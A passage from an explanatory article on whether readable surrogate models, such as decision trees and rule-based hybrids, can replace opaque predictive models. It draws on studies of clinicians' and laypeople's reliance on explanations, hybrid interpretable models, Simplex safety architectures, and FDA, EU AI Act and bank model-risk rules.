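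The rule described the records correctly. Asthmatic patients with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withhold the treatment that had kept them alive. An accuracy test on the same records couldn't reveal the danger, because the asthmatic patients in the test set had also received intensive care.

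The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care that lowered their death rate, and a network might then recommend sending them home. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, where they could correct the weight for asthma by hand.

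Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with some pairwise interactions on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and anyone editing the model could delete that term or redraw it. The graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns the 1990s researchers had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier or more aggressive care.

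The graph showed only that something was odd, so readers of the model still needed to know how hospitals treat asthma. Other oddities in the model remain unexplained, such as jumps in the risk from age at 67 and 86. Retirement or a change of insurance might explain the first jump, and doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, but Caruana and colleagues couldn't rule out that the jumps were accidents of the data. The case shows that reading a model can expose a dangerous fault that accuracy tests miss, but not how often readers would find one.

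### What a surrogate would have shown

If the researchers had trained a decision tree to imitate the neural network, a faithful tree would also have given asthmatic patients a low risk, because it would have copied the network's mistake. But the mistake might have been visible as a branch for asthma.

Suppose a decision tree built to imitate a hospital's neural network has a branch that sends asthmatic patients home. If the hospital used the tree only to explain the network, doctors would learn of a likely fault, but the network would keep sending those patients home. An inspector who examined the tree in place of the network would have good reason to reject the network. If the tree had replaced the network, the hospital could correct the branch and use the corrected tree immediately. The correction would lower the tree's fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the network's, so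 an engineer who judged the tree by fidelity alone would think the correction had made it worse.

A small tree might also have no branch for asthma. It could reproduce the pattern through a related variable, such as wheezing, which would make the mistake harder to recognise. Or it could leave the pattern out, which would make the tree safer than the network, but an inspector who found nothing wrong with the tree might approve the network too.

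### Do doctors agree on what to remove?

In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (2020), Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues had twelve doctors at a German hospital review eight graphs from a similar model, which predicted deaths in intensive care. Four of the graphs fitted medical knowledge and four contradicted it.

The doctors correctly judged 83% of yes-or-no statements about the graphs, where guessing would get about half right, and they typically felt certain that they understood them. But they disagreed about which graphs to keep in the model, with an agreement score of 0.01 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues think the doctors applied different standards. Some would keep an odd graph and treat the model's output with caution, while others wanted every graph to match what they knew.

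A hospital that relies on this kind of review therefore needs to decide in advance what justifies removing part of a model. Otherwise the model that patients get will depend on which doctor reviewed it.

### Flats with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most careful experiments on reading a model during use. The researchers recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the sale prices of New York flats with help from a model. Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only its output. The model used either two variables (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same flats, and the models gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all of them, so differences in behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

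People who saw the two-variable formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an opaque model with eight variables. People would on average have been more accurate if they had copied the model.

The researchers also included flats whose prices the model got badly wrong. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. For an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, it added $700,000 for two extra bathrooms that hardly anyone would need. People who could see the formula could have noticed this, but they usually stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't see it.

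| Experiment | People | What was different | Correcting the large mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with the formula visible |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Worse with the formula visible |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No significant difference |
| 4, no warning | 397 | People no longer had to guess the model's output | Worse with the formula visible |
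| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual mix of rooms | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, with people who are busy with a formula paying less attention to the flat. The warning in the fourth experiment removed the disadvantage, which supports this explanation. Making an estimate first may have worked in the same way, by getting people to look at each flat before they saw the model's numbers. A hospital could try asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the tree's output, and flagging unusual patients.

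Reading the formula did help the researchers. They designed the strange flats after noticing how much weight it put on bathrooms, a weakness that would have taken much more work to find in an opaque model. As in the pneumonia case, the formula helped people looking for faults in the model, but not people trying to price one flat after another.

These results apply quite directly to replacement because the visible formula was the model itself, not an explanation of another one. But the participants were laypeople and the model was a linear formula, so doctors using a short decision tree might behave differently.

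### A surrogate that won approval for a biased model

A readable surrogate can also persuade people to accept a model they would otherwise reject. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested this with the bail model whose rules used race and gender. They showed 41 law students with at least some knowledge of bail decisions either the model's real rules or one of three high-fidelity surrogates. The students then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

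| What the students saw | Share who would trust the model |
|---|---|
| The model's real rules, which use race and gender | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender, past jail terms and missed court dates | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of these four variables | 70% |
| Surrogate with past jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that students were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model after seeing the last surrogate as after seeing the real rules. The effect is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but the ratio is very imprecise. Each group had about ten students, so the 9.1% who trusted the model after seeing the real rules was probably one person. If one more student in that group had trusted it, the ratio would have been about five.

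The experiment measured whether the students trusted the model, not whether they caught wrong decisions about defendants. Although the students had read a warning that the explanations showed only correlations, most of those who saw a surrogate without race or gender approved the model. In a small follow-up, six other students could ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated people of different races, and only one of them trusted the model.

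If the last surrogate made the bail decisions itself, the students would at least be reading the rules actually in use. But their written reasons were mostly about whether race and gender appeared in the rules, and people who judged a replacement that way would overlook proxies for either.

### Clinicians with and without explanations

Nicolson and colleagues tested clinicians with a network like the one Rudin describes for identifying birds. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. The network's explanation is roughly that the fetus in the image looks like, for example, a 30-week fetus it was trained on.

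Each clinician judged 65 images three times. Their average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the network's estimate, and 14.3 days with the estimate and the explanation. The last improvement could easily be due to chance, or to practice. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% of images, which could also be due to chance. Six clinicians did better with explanations and four did worse, one of them by 4.6 days. Nothing the researchers knew about the clinicians beforehand predicted who would benefit.

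A study of ten people can miss a modest benefit, and these clinicians normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. Still, the network alone was off by only 9.4 days on average. The clinicians would have been more accurate if they had accepted every estimate, but they didn't do so even when they saw the explanations.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, covers 13 studies of how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Performance improved in five, didn't change in six and got worse in two. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports more favorable results, with better diagnostic performance in 23 of 34 studies. But some of these gains may come from the predictions and not the explanations. In one of the review's examples, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%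 when clinicians used an AI system that included explanations. If we made the same before-and-after comparison in the ultrasound study, we would attribute an improvement of 9.2 days to the explanations, although 7.8 of those days came from the estimates alone.

Better average accuracy also doesn't mean people catch more errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions, and help from a language model raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. Their response to the model's advice depended heavily on whether it came with a supporting citation.

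| Situation | Without a citation | With a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the model's answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician resists the model's answer | 92% | 35% |

With a citation, physicians accepted good corrections 43 percentage points more often and resisted bad advice 57 points less often. If the citations caused these changes, they would raise overall accuracy whenever the model had more than about 1.3 chances to correct a physician for every chance to mislead one (57 ÷ 43). An accurate model would quite likely exceed that ratio, so physicians can become more accurate on average while getting worse at catching its errors. A citation isn't a readable model, but a tidy decision tree could reassure people in much the same way.

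Explanations may also fail to expose a systematic fault. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes a study in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Advice from a biased model lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations that came with the advice didn't help them recognise the bias.

In a study described in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, clinicians received a mix of correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who saw explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the incorrect ones. The user's experience also seems to matter. In dermatology experiments described in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), explanations made laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice, while experienced doctors resisted it better.

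Encouraging doctors to overrule a model more often wouldn't solve the problem alone. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the AI's recommendation 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in only 33 of those cases. To find out whether its decision tree helps doctors catch errors, a hospital has to run a test that includes cases where the tree is wrong, and compare doctors who can see the tree's branches with doctors who see only its output.

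### Too much to read

Inspecting a model before use works only if people can read all of it. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, each with its own graph. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with 4,456 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees, but someone who spent a minute on each graph would need about 74 hours to read them all.

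Caruana and colleagues looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk, rather than reading the whole model. This is a sensible way to explain a high predicted risk, but it would not reveal an error like the one about asthma, because a term that wrongly lowers the risk is never among those that raise it most.

Hegselmann and colleagues kept their model small enough to review by cutting the inputs from 714 to 34 and limiting the number of paired terms. This lowered its AUC from 0.872 to 0.850. Doctors still found some graphs hard to read. They complained about risks that jumped up and down with small changes in a reading and graphs of two variables that showed only faint patterns.

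*BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the graphs in standard additive models are often too irregular to check against what experts know. BAM is an additive model in which every term is a single hill or valley over two variables. For example, a model of survival on the Titanic has three terms, one of which is a hill over women in first class.

Koike compared a 15-term version with standard additive models on six datasets. In predicting bicycle hire, the 15-term version had 34% lower error than a model with one curve per variable, but 34% higher error than a model that also had terms for pairs of variables. On Californian house prices, its error was 7% higher than the first model's and 27% higher than the second's. More terms generally improved accuracy, so a hospital could choose how many terms to read in return for better predictions. Koike didn't test whether people find more faults in these simpler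 graphs.

Another approach is to restrict the curves before training. *ParamBoost* (2026) describes an additive model whose builder can require a curve to be smooth, or to only rise or only fall, with a modest loss of accuracy. Such a restriction could have stopped the pneumonia model from treating asthma as protective, but only if someone had suspected the problem before seeing the graph.

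## Can the surrogate take only some of the cases?

A surrogate can replace the opaque model for only some of the cases. The hospital could use a few readable rules for the patients on whom they work well and keep the opaque alarm for everyone else. Researchers call this a hybrid model. It suits tasks where no fully interpretable model is accurate enough but many of the cases are easy.

In most hybrids, the interpretable part is trained on real outcomes, so it isn't strictly a surrogate. The builder uses the opaque model's outputs only to work out how accuracy would change if the interpretable part took over a group of cases. But it does replace the opaque model on the cases it covers, as a surrogate could.

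### Rules first, opaque model second

*Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute* (Wang, 2019) presents an early method. One of its models predicts heart disease in three steps.

1. Predict heart disease if the patient is under 35 with a maximum heart rate of at least 178, or if cholesterol, a heart scan and the state of the blood vessels are all outside set limits.
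2. Otherwise, predict no heart disease if the patient is over 40 and doesn't have one particular type of chest pain.
3. Otherwise, use the opaque model's prediction.

A doctor could question the first rule, since a maximum heart rate of 178 is normal for a healthy young adult, but nobody could question the third step in the same way.

In this literature, "transparency" means the share of cases that the interpretable part decides. An opaque model has a transparency of 0 and a fully interpretable one has a transparency of 1. Wang's program looks for the rules that minimise

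share of cases wrong + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × transparency

θ₁ is the penalty for each extra rule, and θ₂ is the reward for covering more cases. Suppose θ₁ is 0.001 and θ₂ is 0.02. The hospital's alarm is wrong on 8% of cases, so it scores 0.08 alone. Three rules that cover 60% of the patients without adding errors lower the score to 0.08 + 0.003 − 0.012 = 0.071, so the program selects the hybrid. Five rules that cover 80% but raise the error rate to 10% score 0.10 + 0.005 − 0.016 = 0.089, which is worse than the alarm alone.

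### How much the rules can take over

Wang measured how many cases the rules could decide before the hybrid became less accurate than the opaque model. The ranges cover three types of opaque model, except for the restaurant reviews, which had only one.

| Prediction | Opaque model's accuracy | Share the rules could take |
|---|---|---|
| Default on a credit card | 82% | 89–91% |
| Delinquency among young people | 90–91% | 61–82% |
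| Reoffending after prison | 69–74% | 65–82% |
| Whether a review is positive | 76% | 43% |
| Readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10–26% |

None of these hybrids had more than five rules. Wang seems to have used the test cases to pick the best figures, which probably makes them slightly too high. The figures are lowest for the only hospital task, but so few rules make a very restrictive model, and an additive model might have covered more patients.

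Accuracy can fall quickly once the rules take more cases than they can decide without loss. Wang also predicted which of 51,228 online appeals for medical bills would raise less than a tenth of their target. A neural network that used the first week's donations was right 96% of the time. In a hybrid, seven rules that used only information available at launch decided 82% of cases, and the network decided the rest. The hybrid was right 77% of the time overall. If the network kept its usual accuracy on its share, the rules were right in only about 73% of the cases they decided.

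Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, added a version that uses a weighted sum instead of rules. It predicts yes if the total is above an upper threshold, predicts no if it is below a lower one, and sends anything in between to the opaque model. Wang and Lin plotted accuracy against transparency, the share of cases the interpretable part handles, for both versions. Accuracy in predicting incomes from census data stayed almost flat until the interpretable part handled about half the cases, and accuracy in predicting delinquency stayed almost flat until it handled about 80%. For two other tasks, predicting who would accept a shop coupon and whom New York police would frisk, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

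### Can a hybrid beat its own opaque model?

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, argue that a surrogate can sometimes take only some of the cases. Giving the easy cases to a simple model leaves the opaque model fewer opportunities to fit accidents in its training data, but an opaque model that learns from too few cases will overfit them. Their theory predicts a best level of transparency, meaning the share of cases the simple model handles. This level is higher with more training data and lower with a more complex opaque model. The proof assumes that some hybrid of the two models could predict every case perfectly, which is unrealistic for outcomes like re-arrest. Ferry and colleagues recommend finding the best level by experiment.

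They also distinguish hybrids by which part the builder trains first. If the opaque model is trained first, the rules can take over cases it is known to get wrong. All earlier methods worked this way. Training the rules first lets the builder specialize the opaque model for the cases the rules leave. Ferry and colleagues do this by giving errors on those cases more weight in training, for example 2.7 or 7.4 times the weight of errors on the others.

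Their program, HybridCORELS, can train the parts in either order. The user sets a minimum transparency, and the program searches for the best list of rules that meets it. Wang's method offers less control. On the census data, a small change in the reward for coverage made transparency jump from 0 to about 50%, and repeated runs with the same settings gave different results.

On the census data and a larger set of employment records, HybridCORELS gave about 70% of cases to rules without losing accuracy. On the COMPAS data, some hybrids did better than the opaque model alone. One was right on 68.1% of test cases and had three rules, which decided 42.7% of them:

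- no past offences and aged 30 or over: predict no re-arrest
- more than five past offences and aged 24 to 30: predict re-arrest
- one to three past offences and aged 30 or over: predict no re-arrest.

A random forest decided the rest.

### Passing hard cases down a line of trees

*Multistage Defer Trees for Hybrid Interpretability* (Heile, Seltzer and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, uses several small decision trees. Each leaf either gives an answer or defers its cases to the next tree. Cases that every tree defers go to an opaque model.

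The builder sets a penalty for deferring. If the penalty is 0.05 mistakes per deferred case, a leaf with 100 patients should defer them only if that avoids more than five mistakes. After each stage, the program retrains the opaque model and the next tree with extra weight on the deferred cases and others like them. A model for bicycle hire used two trees, with 13 leaves in total, ahead of the opaque model.

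The table shows accuracy on five of the datasets when the opaque model, XGBoost, could decide at most a quarter of the cases.

| Dataset | Single tree | Hybrid | XGBoost alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 70.5% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
| Californian house prices | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| Wine quality | 83.4% | 87.9% | 88.6% |
| Phishing websites | 95.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| RL (a benchmark task) | 76.1% | 79.7% | 82.8% |

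The hybrid is most useful on the middle three datasets, where it closes most or all of the gap. On the credit data, the opaque model again has almost no advantage. On the last dataset, deferring a quarter of the cases isn't enough to close most of the gap. With about 40% deferred, hybrids came within two percentage points of XGBoost on all 25 datasets in the study.

A reader of these trees can also see why a case went to the opaque model, because the simple model makes the decision to defer. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), which develops other algorithms for the same purpose, makes this point.

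### Which patients are left unexplained?

Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 test patients deteriorate, and that the hospital's rules decide 600 of the 1,000 cases as accurately as the alarm did. The alarm still decides the other 400. It made 80 mistakes across all 1,000 patients, and most of those would be among the harder patients.

| Decided by | Patients | Who deteriorate | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
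| Rules | 600 | 20 | 10 | 98.3% |
| Opaque alarm | 400 | 180 | 70 | 82.5% |
| Whole hybrid | 1,000 | 200 | 80 | 92.0% |

The hybrid is right on 590 + 330 = 920 patients, the same number as the alarm alone. If the rules were one percentage point less accurate than the alarm on the 600 patients they handle, overall accuracy would fall by 0.6 points, to 91.4%.

The system's transparency is 60%, but the rules decide only 10% of the cases in which a patient deteriorates. Doctors could read why the system considers healthy-looking patients safe, but would have no explanation for most of the patients in danger. The opaque model's error rate is also about ten times that of the rules. Although these numbers are invented, Heile and colleagues found that an opaque model's error rate on deferred cases can be more than ten times the simple model's error rate on the others.

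The same problem arises in Wang's delinquency data, where one hybrid covers 78% of the young people with a single rule, which predicts that they will not become delinquent. Every prediction of delinquency therefore comes from the opaque model, so the people with most reason to ask for an explanation can't get one.

The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* suggests a similar division for intensive care, with traditional scores for initial screening and machine learning for a closer look at high-risk patients. This untested proposal would save computing time, but a patient whom the simple score wrongly clears would never reach the more accurate model.

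A hospital can still choose rules that cover the most dangerous cases. If the first rule raises the alarm for every patient with dangerously low oxygen, the opaque model can't overrule it. Ferry and colleagues suggest that an inspector might certify the rule-based part of a hybrid, while a committee of experts checks the opaque decisions. Higher transparency leaves the committee with less work.

### Routing that fails at a new hospital

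Wang, Ferry and Heile tested their hybrids on cases held out from the same datasets, so their results don't show how the hybrids perform when conditions change. The routing rule is a particular concern because it can send difficult patients to the surrogate when the opaque model would have classified them correctly.

In the earlier example, nurses at one hospital gave oxygen to exactly the patients who breathed fast. Suppose a hybrid uses a rule to clear everyone who isn't on oxygen and sends the rest to the opaque alarm, which goes off for fast breathing. At that hospital, the rule clears 800 of 1,000 patients, all of them breathing normally. At the neighbouring hospital, it also clears 800, but 80 of those are breathing fast, and the alarm would have gone off for all 80 if the hybrid had used it on them.

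Transparency is 80% at both hospitals, so counting how many patients take each route wouldn't reveal the problem, but running the opaque alarm in the background on every patient would. However, if the builder trained the alarm to concentrate on the cases the rules don't cover, it may be a poor check on the rules' decisions.

### Who gets the readable decision?

None of the three rules in the COMPAS hybrid applies to defendants under 24, so the random forest decides all their cases. In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured such differences by age, sex and race on the COMPAS, census and employment data. They used four methods for building hybrids and trained about a thousand versions with each setting.

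In several instances, rules decided nearly everyone in one group and almost nobody in another, a gap approaching 100 percentage points. Gaps were usually largest when both parts of the hybrid decided a substantial share of the cases. On the COMPAS data, Wang's method generally used rules less often for African-American defendants than for other racial groups.

Routing could also be arbitrary for individuals. Hybrids with nearly the same accuracy often routed the same person differently, so whether a defendant got a readable decision could depend on which version a court installed.

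When Jabbar Zare and colleagues made HybridCORELS reject any rule list with a gap between groups above five points in the training data, the gaps on new COMPAS cases shrank with little loss of accuracy, but the arbitrariness for individuals remained. Equal routing also doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because the rules may be less accurate than the opaque model for one group but not another.

### The cost of keeping both

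Wang argues that a hybrid saves money because rules need only a few inputs, while the opaque model may need expensive medical tests. The hospital saves this money only if staff can wait for the rules' output before ordering the tests. It also has to keep paying for the alarm, and to test and monitor the rules, the alarm and the routing between them. If the vendor updates the alarm, the engineer may have to fit the rules again, because the best way to divide patients between the rules and the alarm depended on the old version's mistakes.

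### The simple controller as a backup

Control engineers often reverse the arrangement, using the complicated model for routine work and keeping a simple one as a backup. In the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) credits to Sha in 2001, a high-performance controller runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simpler, verified controller if the machine gets too close to danger. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems. Later uses include aircraft and spacecraft.

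*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the conditions for the guarantee. A state is admissible if it meets every safety requirement. It is recoverable if the backup controller can keep the machine in recoverable states permanently from that state. The monitor must switch to the backup controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states, with enough margin for anything that could happen before the next check.

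For example, suppose a robot with a top speed of 2 metres per second is heading for a wall, and the backup controller simply brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The stopping distance from top speed is

2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

If the monitor checks ten times a second, the robot can travel at most 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor should therefore switch to braking once the wall is less than 1.2 metres away, so that the robot won't hit it whatever the neural network does.

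This guarantee holds regardless of the network's accuracy or how closely the backup imitates it. Like any such proof, though, it depends on the engineers' model of the robot, including its brakes and distance sensor. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that extra copies of a learned component may not help with a faulty sensor reading, because they can all make the same mistake.

The guarantee also covers only safety, so a robot that stops in front of every obstacle can meet it and still never reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such systems for vehicles focus on dangers like collisions rather than on whether the vehicle can still complete its task.

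Switching too early wastes the better controller's abilities, and *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* (2019) identifies sudden handovers as another problem. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the learned controller more freedom by choosing between several verified backups. Their system stayed safe when they introduced faults, even though the main controller was a network trained by imitation.

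In the traditional design, the backup stays in charge once it has taken over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) presents a design that returns control to the neural network when it is safe, and retrains the network on the situations that caused the switch. One of the test cases was an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin.

A small decision tree could serve as the backup if engineers can verify it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the safe controller needn't match the advanced one's abilities and only has to maintain or restore safety within a defined range of conditions. Training the tree for high fidelity to the network would therefore be a mistake, because the tree has to work best in the states where the network is about to fail, and copying the network is least useful there.

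Only part of this design would work for the hospital's alarm. A fixed rule like the one for low oxygen would guarantee a warning but not the patient's recovery, because no treatment is as predictable as a robot's brakes.

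## What must be shown before a surrogate goes into use?

Someone has to decide that the hospital's tree is good enough to replace the alarm, whether for all patients or only some. Regulators set part of the standard, but they wrote their rules for predictive models in general, so applying them to a surrogate takes some interpretation.

### A readable alarm is still a medical device

The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, revised its guidance on decision-support software for clinicians in January 2026. Under US law, such software doesn't count as a medical device if it meets four criteria:

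1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis or a single test result.
3. It offers a professional recommendations to consider, not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

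The FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. This would apply even to a short tree whose branches a doctor can follow. One of the FDA's examples, which closely resembles the hospital's alarm, is software that analyses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. It fails all four criteria, so it is a device. Replacing the alarm with a tree therefore wouldn't free the hospital's supplier from device regulation.

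The FDA has left open when a decision becomes time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is a device, but the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against comparable software that estimates a patient's longer-term risk.

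For less urgent tools, a surrogate that only explains an opaque model might help meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developers built and tested the software, along with information about the individual patient. This recommendation also covers complex and proprietary software, so the underlying model doesn't have to be interpretable. In one example, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because doctors can't find out which variables most influenced its suggestions. A surrogate could list variables, but they might not be the ones the opaque model used. The FDA doesn't recommend a minimum fidelity for explanations.

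### Changing a model that already has authorisation

The manufacturer of an FDA-authorised alarm might want to replace it with the tree. For most devices, a manufacturer must make a new submission before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Replacing the model that determines which patients get help would almost certainly be such a change, however closely the tree matched the alarm in testing.

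The manufacturer can avoid a second submission if the FDA has already authorised a plan for the change. The FDA's current guidance on such plans is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The December 2024 version lists three parts of a plan: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for testing them against acceptance criteria set in advance, and an assessment of benefits and risks. A manufacturer might be able to include a switch to a tree, but it would have to specify the change from the start. If the tree then missed the criteria, the manufacturer would probably need a new submission to install it.

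The December 2024 version also states that test data should be independent of the data used to build the model, generally come from several other sites, and represent the intended patients in characteristics such as age, sex, ethnicity and severity of disease.

The test patients should also be new to both the surrogate and the alarm it imitates. If the test set includes patients from the alarm's own training data, the alarm may have memorised their outcomes and will look more accurate than it is. The vendor may keep that training data secret, so the safest choice is to test on patients admitted after the vendor finished the alarm.

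The guidance is for manufacturers. It is less clear what a hospital must do if it trains its own tree on a vendor's alarm.

### The European rules and their dates

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices, credit scores and tools that predict reoffending. Providers must make these systems transparent enough for users to interpret the output properly. They must also enable people to oversee the systems, which includes understanding their limits, resisting the tendency to over-rely on them, and overriding them. In some cases, a person significantly affected by a decision can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

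An explanatory surrogate could help with oversight, but the Act doesn't specify how closely an explanation must match the model. If the surrogate and the opaque model give different results for a person, the surrogate is a poor basis for explaining the decision to them. A surrogate that replaces the opaque model would probably be either a new system or a substantial modification of the old one. Either way, the provider would have to assess whether it complies with the Act.

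The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. According to the National Law Review, credit assessment is in the first group and medical devices are in the second.

The right to an explanation covers only the listed sensitive uses. A refused borrower could invoke it, but a patient missed by the ward alarm could not if the alarm is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It is also uncertain when people can start using the right. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the right is outside the chapter that the EU postponed. But that chapter contains the rules that define a high-risk system, so people may be unable to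 use the right before December 2027.

The transitional rules could discourage replacement. The new requirements apply to a high-risk system already in use on the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private hospital could therefore avoid the requirements by keeping its opaque alarm unchanged, but would probably have to meet them if it replaced the alarm with a readable tree in 2029.

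A tree is unlikely to be exempt just because it is simple. The 2026 regulation's categories for bodies that assess AI systems include expert systems and machine learning on structured data, the kind of data the tree uses.

The AI Act applies to aviation mostly through other laws. The 2026 regulation requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI safety components. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers to show that a trained model performs well across its intended operating conditions, and that converting the model for use on board hasn't damaged its properties. A surrogate that only explained a flight system would not provide this evidence. If a surrogate replaced the system, it would be a new learned component, and its developers would need to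 test it under the same conditions.

### Lenders' reasons and banks' models

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, those reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered. Telling an applicant that their score was too low isn't enough.

A surrogate that only explains the lender's model could easily produce false reasons. For example, it might list an applicant's debts as the reason for a refusal when the opaque model relied on missed payments. The applicant could then pay off the debts and be no closer to getting a loan. If the surrogate makes the decisions itself, the lender can take the reasons from the branch that led to the refusal. The regulation doesn't prescribe one method of identifying reasons, so a lender could still use a surrogate to explain an opaque model if the lender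 could show that the reasons were accurate for each applicant.

Banks also have guidance on testing their models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which replaced the framework banks had used since 2011. They also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices.

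The guidance mentions interpretability measures and comparisons with other models as practical ways to assess a model whose theory is hard to evaluate. An explanatory surrogate could therefore be part of the evidence about an opaque model. But validation also includes comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, so the bank has to test the opaque model itself.

A replacement would normally need validation before its first use. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method and excludes rule-based processes with no statistical theory behind them. That exclusion shouldn't apply to a surrogate tree, because a statistical algorithm chose its rules. But the guidance doesn't define how complex a method has to be, so banks might still argue that a short tree isn't a model.

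### An acceptance test for the hospital alarm

None of these rules specifies how much accuracy the hospital can give up. The table sets out a possible test and the basis for each step. The bank guidance wasn't written for hospitals, so it is used here by analogy.

| Step | Basis in published guidance | Inferred from the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Set limits in advance | FDA: acceptance criteria set before testing | The size of the limits |
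| Compare models on real outcomes | Federal Reserve: compare outputs with outcomes; other models can serve as benchmarks | Which models to include |
| Test each group and site | FDA: representative patients, generally from independent sites | A separate limit for each group |
| Have clinicians review disagreements | | The whole step |
| Run the tree silently | | The whole step |
| Set conditions for switching back | Federal Reserve: monitor the model and plan responses to problems | The specific conditions |

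The hospital first has to decide how much worse the tree can perform than the alarm. Suppose it will accept a loss of less than two percentage points in sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients a model flags. A two-point loss would mean missing 20 more of every 1,000 patients who deteriorate, so the hospital should write down what it expects to gain in return, such as faults that staff can find and correct, or fewer blood tests.

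The test also needs a limit on false alarms, because otherwise the tree could pass by raising alarms much more often. If the hospital chose these limits after seeing the results, it could choose ones that the tree happened to meet.

### Four candidates, one set of patients

The hospital should test four options on the same patients: the surrogate, the opaque alarm, a tree trained directly on outcomes, and current practice with no tree or alarm. In England, current practice would usually be NEWS2.

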